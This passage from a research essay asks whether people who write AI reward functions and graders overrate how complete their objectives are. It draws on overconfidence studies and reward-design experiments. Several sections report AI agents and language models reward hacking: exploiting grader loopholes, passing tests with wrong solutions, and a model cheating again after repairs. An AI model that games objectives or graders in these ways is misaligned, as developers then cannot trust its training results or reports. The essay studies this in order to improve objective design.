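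In the three experiments with developers, those with longer lists were also more likely to call themselves good or very good at building the system, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Before the experiment, Jørgensen had asked the Ukrainian developers about their general competence, and the two groups had given nearly the same answers.

Jørgensen gives several possible explanations, which his experiments couldn't separate. Listing risks may make people feel that they have them under control. People may also judge the total risk by the last one they thought of, which is usually minor. Of the 25 Polish developers who made longer lists, 15 rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three rated their last one that way. Or people may take the difficulty of finding another risk as a sign that few remain. Sanna and Schwarz found in 2004 that students who listed 12 ways to fail an exam expected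 a better result than students who listed three.

If requirements work the same way, an author will start with the important ones and end with trivial ones, such as that the cleaning robot must not beep after nine in the evening. When the author struggles to think of another, the list will feel finished, even though the author has only run out of ideas. The line about the hall may still be missing. Jørgensen did not measure this, since he asked how sure people were of a project, not of their lists. He also chose simple systems so that extra effort would be unlikely to uncover a serious new risk. An author whose extra effort does uncover a serious gap has a better specification and some reason to be more confident in it.

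The fault-tree research seems to point the other way. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw the full diagram thought a car was more likely to fail to start than people who saw shortened ones. The results may differ because these people read a list of major causes that someone else had written, while Jørgensen's participants had to produce their own and felt it getting harder. A reviewer who receives a finished list is more like the people in the fault-tree study, and the list's author is more like Jørgensen's developers. But Koriat and colleagues' participants also wrote their own lists, of reasons for and against each answer to a quiz question, and became less overconfident. Perhaps a quiz question has so few reasons that they never reached the trivial ones.

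People can also think of many ways something could be missing from their list without changing their overall view much. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, showed 32 men with experience of planning searches for lost people a map with a marked search area of 29 square kilometres, where a fictional hunter had gone missing. On average they put the chance that he was outside the area at 17%. Half of them, whose average was 19%, then estimated the chance of each of five ways he could have left it. These estimates added up to 72%, but when Hill asked again for the overall chance, they said 22%. The other half considered five parts of the search area instead, and their estimate that he was outside fell from 16% to 14%. Because the hunter was fictional, there was no true location to show which half was more accurate.

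Jørgensen recommends that developers first estimate the hours for a project without problems, then add hours for each risk, and finally add a buffer for unidentified risks, so that a feeling about the list doesn't influence the estimate. Someone writing requirements could similarly allow for missing ones. The fault-tree results suggest that a guess at this allowance would be too low, so it would be better to base it on records of how many requirements were found after earlier lists seemed finished.

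### Differences from writing a specification

Diagnosing cars and searching for documents are not much like writing a specification, so the gaps above may not be the same size for specifications. The lawyers had to guess other people's vocabulary, which someone writing down their own wishes doesn't have to do. They also had to estimate what share of the relevant documents they had found, whereas a single serious omission makes a specification incomplete. This makes overconfidence about a specification easier to avoid in one way, because an author who always assumes that something is missing will usually be right. But that assumption doesn't help the author tell complete specifications from incomplete ones.

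Specification authors can also get feedback that the lawyers couldn't. If the robot sweeps dirt into the hall on its first day, the owner will see it, but a lawyer who never receives a document has no similar way of learning that it exists. Specification authors get this feedback only if somebody is watching the system in the situation where the gap matters. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. On an ordinary day, this would have made no difference. Such cases come to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often engineers overlook a requirement.

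In all these tasks, people had to produce the missing items from memory. They are much better at recognising items than recalling them. When Blair and Maron gave lawyers the same documents to judge several times, the lawyers' judgements were almost perfectly consistent, yet the same lawyers had been satisfied with searches that missed most of the relevant documents. The robot's owner would reject the dirty hall on seeing it. This advantage of recognition may be why generated examples helped the researchers who wrote formulas for dangerous driving situations, though examples can reveal a gap only if they include the unacceptable behaviour.

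The size of the task probably matters too. Earlier tests of searching documents by the words in them had good results on collections of fewer than 800 documents, but Blair and Maron argue that finding everything gets much harder as a collection grows. Someone who can see what is missing from three lines about a kitchen may not be able to do the same for a robot that works throughout a hospital.

Two people can roughly estimate how much is missing by writing their lists separately. Suppose one writes ten requirements for the robot, the other writes eight, and four appear on both lists. The second person thought of four of the first person's ten, so they probably think of about 40% of what matters. If their eight requirements are 40% of the total, there are about 20 in all. The two lists together contain 14, which leaves about six that neither person thought of. The estimate will be too low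 if some requirements are hard for everyone to think of, just as the inspectors in Panko's groups often missed the same errors.

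## Would people who write AI objectives misjudge them in the same way?

Nobody appears to have asked people who write objectives for AI systems how likely their objectives are to be complete, and then checked. For now, any answer has to come from an argument based on spreadsheets, programs and formulas:

1. Authors who hear little about the errors left in their work overrate it.
2. People who write formal objectives hear little, before a system uses them, about what they left out.
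3. Writing a complete objective is at least as hard as the tasks on which researchers have measured overconfidence.

If all three claims are true, people who write formal objectives will probably overrate how complete those objectives are. But they may differ from spreadsheet authors in ways that matter. They are often specialists, they usually test what they write, and many have heard of AI systems exploiting badly written objectives.

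### Authors who hear little about their errors

The claim about feedback has good support from studies of people judging their own finished work. Panko's students who worked alone got no feedback on their errors and were overconfident by 68 points. But the Bosch engineers estimated the number of defects in a piece of code correctly on average, and the students Panko had warned about earlier failures were almost exactly right on average before they started building. Both groups had been given a reason to expect errors. The claim is therefore safest for authors who have just finished something and have no particular reason to think it is faulty.

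Tournament chess players overrate themselves despite constant feedback, though, so giving writers of objectives more feedback might not be enough to correct them.

### What writers learn before use

The claim that these writers get little feedback is the weakest of the three, because most reward functions get some testing. A developer typically trains an agent with a formula, watches what the agent does and changes the formula if the behaviour looks wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight groups of self-driving car researchers who described how they designed their reward functions had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed had also used it. These developers get far more feedback than a student who hands in a wall bid.

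Booth and colleagues also tested whether this feedback is enough. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning (training by reward), most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a simple game, played on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its goal is to spend as few of the 200 steps as possible hungry. The experts chose four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They could train agents and revise the rewards, and the food and water moved to new corners for each new agent.

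The researchers then calculated the best possible behaviour under each expert's final reward function. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions led to the right behaviour. In the hardest, with food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. More than half of the experts had therefore written an objective that rewarded the wrong behaviour in some layouts, after trying about four reward functions each.

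One expert chose rewards that sound sensible but can lead an agent trained to get the highest score never to eat. The expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best (1 per step), being only hungry is better than being only thirsty (0.3 against −0.35), and being both is worst (−1). Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that reaches the food without becoming thirsty scores 2.7 on the way and about 10 while it eats, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty, for a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it can score up to 8.4 in the same time.

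Of the 30 experts, 83% ranked how good each situation was, as this one did, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Training an agent could have exposed the mistake, but only four of the 12 possible layouts put the food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing such a layout. Anyone who did see an agent go hungry might have blamed the learning algorithm, which they could also change.

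Some of the experts may have known that their reward functions were imperfect when time ran out. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring misplaced satisfaction in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. The practitioners had 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's preferred clip marked in each pair, and could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. They adjusted the weights until they were satisfied, without training an agent. Six of them also got a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences.

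The agents the researchers trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people with the score and 20% for the five without it. The standard error for the five was also 20 points, which is possible only if one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four's almost never did. Four of the five had therefore stopped at weights that didn't work. Each person had made about 50 adjustments, so they may have said they were satisfied partly because they were tired. Still, checking the weights against 15 examples had not been enough for those four to notice the problem.

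### How hard the task is

In Booth's game the objective was only four numbers, and 53% of the experts got it wrong. That falls between the share of faulty work for the wall (38%) and for the income statement built alone (86%). Recognising a good reward function is also hard. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between two finished reward functions for the same food-and-water game. The practitioners chose the better one 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. When they saw a score for how well each function agreed with an expert's preferences, they chose correctly 93% of the time.

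Published objectives can fail too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots, and the researchers judged the trained robots by each benchmark's own score. On tests of a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained behaviours reached at least 75% of the benchmark's score, and two raters from the research team found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple scripts, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and these scored about as well. The benchmark's scores for walking and crawling were therefore incomplete. Two raters are a small panel, but few people would accept hopping while facing backwards as walking.

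*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) provides evidence against the claim about difficulty. Fifteen people, recruited online as non-experts, watched videos of tasks no harder than the wall, such as a robot moving a suitcase. They had to write a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and a reward function that would produce the same behaviour. In the first study, 82% of the goals and 53% of the reward functions were wrong. In two follow-up studies, which changed the videos or simplified the rewards, about a third or fewer were wrong.

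People also tended to add too much to a goal, such as that the robot is holding the suitcase, although it puts the suitcase down before the end. Only about 2.7% of the wrong goals left out a fact. (The paper prints this share as 0.027%, apparently by mistake, and one of its tables labels all the wrong goals as incomplete, which contradicts the text.) But participants had a video of the right behaviour and a list of six or seven facts to choose from. They never had to think of a requirement that nobody had written down, as the owner of the cleaning robot did with the dirt in the hall.

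The difficulty claim is therefore plausible for open-ended objectives but doubtful for small, closed ones. If an objective is easy to specify completely, the hard-easy effect would suggest that its author will be only slightly overconfident, or even underconfident.

### What the writers believed

Few of these studies recorded what the writers believed, and none did so in a form that can be compared with the results. Booth and colleagues report no confidence ratings. Muslimani and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their choices between reward functions, but they used a rating scale and asked only once for each set of choices. In the spacecraft study, participants with the agreement score rated themselves more successful than those without it, and their agents were in fact more successful. This is slight evidence that people can tell when they have done better, but it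 can't show whether either group overrated itself.

People's sense of ease was less reliable in the study by Rani and colleagues. Of the 15 people who wrote specifications, 13 found goals easier to write than rewards, but they got more of the goals wrong. Finding a task easy probably goes with being sure of the answer, though the two aren't the same. The closest measurement of confidence is still from Siu and colleagues. Their participants judged other people's formulas, were right 45% of the time, and were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

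Language models now write many reward functions and graders, and the evidence on them has the same gap. Researchers have found that models are overconfident about their own code, but that is different from asking a model whether its grader accepts bad work.

### Training as a search for loopholes

An agent in training tries many behaviours and repeats those that score well. This amounts to a search for gaps in the objective, including ones nobody has thought of. Spreadsheet authors have no comparable search for errors in their work, and this difference is the best reason to expect writers of AI objectives to judge their own work more accurately.

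Training can reveal many problems that developers missed in an earlier review. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, describes how the developers audited their environments (the tasks and the programs that grade them) before training began. During training, they still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks instead of closing loopholes, and the developers had kept auditing because they expected trouble, so the number doesn't show whether they were overconfident.

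But training reveals a loophole only if the agent reaches it and somebody notices, and which loopholes an agent reaches depends on its ability. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models look for solutions to programming tasks that would pass the grader but behave differently from a correct reference solution. On 49 tasks, a weaker model succeeded on 22% and a stronger one on 58%. A developer who trained only the weaker model might reasonably conclude that most of the graders were sound, and then use them to train the stronger one.

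Whether people notice a flawed objective depends on what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people watched videos and rated how well robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed closely with the benchmark's scores for simple jobs such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly for assisting patients (0.36). One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that force is hard to judge from a video.

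Automatic monitoring has a similar limit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, says that the developers screened their environments for loopholes before training and audited the models' behaviour throughout. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, and the developers set the reward for those attempts to zero. This removed the incentive for the cheating they confirmed, but not for any they missed. The low rate is good evidence that obvious cheating was rare, but weaker evidence that the objectives were complete.

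Finding and closing a loophole could also make people who write AI objectives overconfident. Panko suspected that spreadsheet authors who catch a few errors conclude that they are good at catching errors. Some extra confidence after a repair is justified, but how much depends on how many loopholes there were. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found graders that could be cheated on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). They also used a weaker language model to repeatedly find and repair loopholes in several sets of tasks. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, had cheated on 295 of these tasks before the repairs. Given three more attempts at each afterwards, it cheated again on 94 (32%).

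A grader that has been repaired after a successful attack may therefore be riskier than one picked at random. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because they come from different tasks and different attacks. But students who had changed their wall sheets were likewise more likely to have a faulty one than students who had found nothing to change. Rajan found that human repairs of graders also leave loopholes. After the maintainers of one set of programming tasks had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing faulty ones, 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong solution.

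### Writers who know that objectives fail

Many developers know that AI systems exploit the objectives they are given. The auditing described above is also expensive, so the people who pay for it can't think that first drafts of objectives are complete. These people might already be well calibrated.

Panko's warning experiment is the best guide to how much knowing about past failures reduces overconfidence. The warning cut students' final overconfidence from 38 points to 14. A developer's knowledge is often vaguer than Panko's warning, because famous failures show that objectives can go wrong, but not how often objectives like the developer's do. Fischhoff and Slovic's vaguer warning hardly lowered confidence.

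An organisation can also be cautious while its individual authors are not. A laboratory may audit every grader because its managers have seen the failure rate across hundreds of them. The person who wrote one may still believe theirs is among the good ones, as most of Panko's students did at the debriefing.

If knowing about past failures affects people who write AI objectives as it did the students, it will reduce their overconfidence but not remove it. Going by the spreadsheet evidence, the gap would then be closer to 14 points than to 68. This is a guess based on one experiment with 55 people, and it assumes that the objectives are about as hard to get right as the spreadsheets were.

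### Teams, reviewers and automatic checks

People usually write important objectives in teams, and Panko's groups of three made far fewer errors and were much less overconfident than students working alone. If the same is true for objectives, teamwork may help more than any warning. But the groups were preparing an income statement with a definite right answer, so a member who knew it could point out a mistake. With an objective, someone has to think of a missing requirement before the team can discuss it, and people who share a background are likely to miss the same ones.

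Reviewers can also disagree with the author about what the objective is for. Muslimani and colleagues note that whoever writes a reward function is often not the person who knows the task. If a reviewer knows patients but can't read the formula, and the programmer can read it but has never scratched someone else's itch, each may assume that the other has thought about force.

Automatic checks are good at finding certain faults. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner has software that can test the three requirements. It could report that

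- no behaviour can satisfy all three, for example because the charger is on the far side of a door that stays shut;
- every behaviour satisfies them, so that they require nothing;
- they reject an example that the owner has marked as good;
- they accept an example that the owner has marked as bad.

The original list would pass all four checks unless the owner had already marked sweeping dirt into the hall as bad, and an owner who had thought of that would have put it in the list. Passing could still make the owner more confident, much as a clean report from a spreadsheet tool could mislead an author who had left out half the crew.

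Running known examples is more reliable than asking a model for its opinion. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to close loopholes, 62% of them also rejected the correct solution, and running them on that solution exposed the fault immediately. A model that judged whether the remaining tests closed the loopholes was wrong in 38% of the cases that could be settled by running the tests. None of this helps with a loophole that nobody has found. To find one, someone has to look for behaviour that the objective accepts but its author would not.

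### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could give 40 people who write objectives for a living one task each, and let them write and test an objective as they normally would. Each would then estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that some unacceptable behaviour satisfies the final version. The question would specify the final version because Panko's students may have counted errors they had already fixed. For a reward function, "satisfies" could mean scoring at least as high as an example of acceptable behaviour that the researchers had prepared.

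Independent searchers, who could be people, AI systems or both, would then try to find such a behaviour, and the researchers would pay them for each success. If authors thought 20% of their objectives were incomplete and the searchers found such a behaviour for 50%, the authors would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Someone has to decide which behaviours are unacceptable. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), fourteen robotics experts designed reward functions for simulated driving over four rounds, and the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and driving off the track, that they had deliberately kept out of the reward. A fixed list is impartial, but it contains only what the researchers thought of. Researchers could instead ask the people who wrote the objectives. To stop them from excusing a loophole to protect their work, researchers could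 mix the behaviours the searchers found with ordinary ones and not say which satisfied the objective, as Blair and Maron did when they gave lawyers documents that the lawyers' own searches had not returned.

Forty authors would be enough to detect a gap of this size. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points, so a stated 20% would be nearly four standard errors away. If the authors' 20% were right, searchers would break about eight objectives, and would break 14 or more only about 2% of the time. If the true rate were 50% and searchers found every loophole, they would break 14 or more about 98% of the time.

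Searchers won't find every loophole, so the measured rate of incomplete objectives is a lower bound. Suppose half of the objectives are incomplete and the search exposes only 60% of those, about the share of errors that one person finds in a spreadsheet. The measured rate would be 30%, or 12 of the 40, and the experiment could easily miss the authors' overconfidence. Missed loopholes can only make authors look less overconfident than they are, or even underconfident, so a large measured gap would be convincing evidence of overconfidence, but a gap of zero would not be convincing evidence that authors are well calibrated.

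Rajan's results illustrate how much measured overconfidence could depend on the strength of the searcher and the definition of a fault. If the people who wrote those 49 graders had put the chance of a fault at 20%, they would have looked almost perfectly calibrated against the weaker searcher's rate of 22%, and overconfident by 38 points against the stronger searcher's 58%. Rajan counted any difference from the reference solution as a fault. If only differences on inputs that the task description mentions are counted, the rates fall to 8% and 22%, and the same people would look too pessimistic by the first rate and about right by the second.

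Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by planting known omissions in some extra objectives and measuring how many the searchers find. They could also have two teams search separately and use the overlap between their finds to estimate roughly how many omissions both missed, as can be done with two people's lists of requirements.

If nearly every objective for a task is incomplete, authors who always state a 95% risk will look well calibrated without having judged their objectives. Tasks on which about half the objectives fail would show whether authors state higher risks for the objectives that searchers go on to break. Booth's food-and-water game is such a task, and it needs no searchers because a computer can work out the best behaviour in all 12 layouts. An easy first step would be to repeat that study with one added question, about the chance that the reward function is wrong in at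 least one layout.

A larger version could test whether training an agent corrects authors' confidence or inflates it. Half of the authors would estimate the chance that searchers would find a loophole in their objective before any training, and the other half would do so after training an agent and closing the loopholes it found. Searchers would then attack both sets of objectives. If the second group's estimates were lower than the first group's by more than the difference in measured rates, this would suggest that closing loopholes made authors more overconfident. With 40 authors in each group, the standard error of the difference between the measured rates would be about 11 points, so only a difference of more than about 22 points would be clearly distinguishable from noise.
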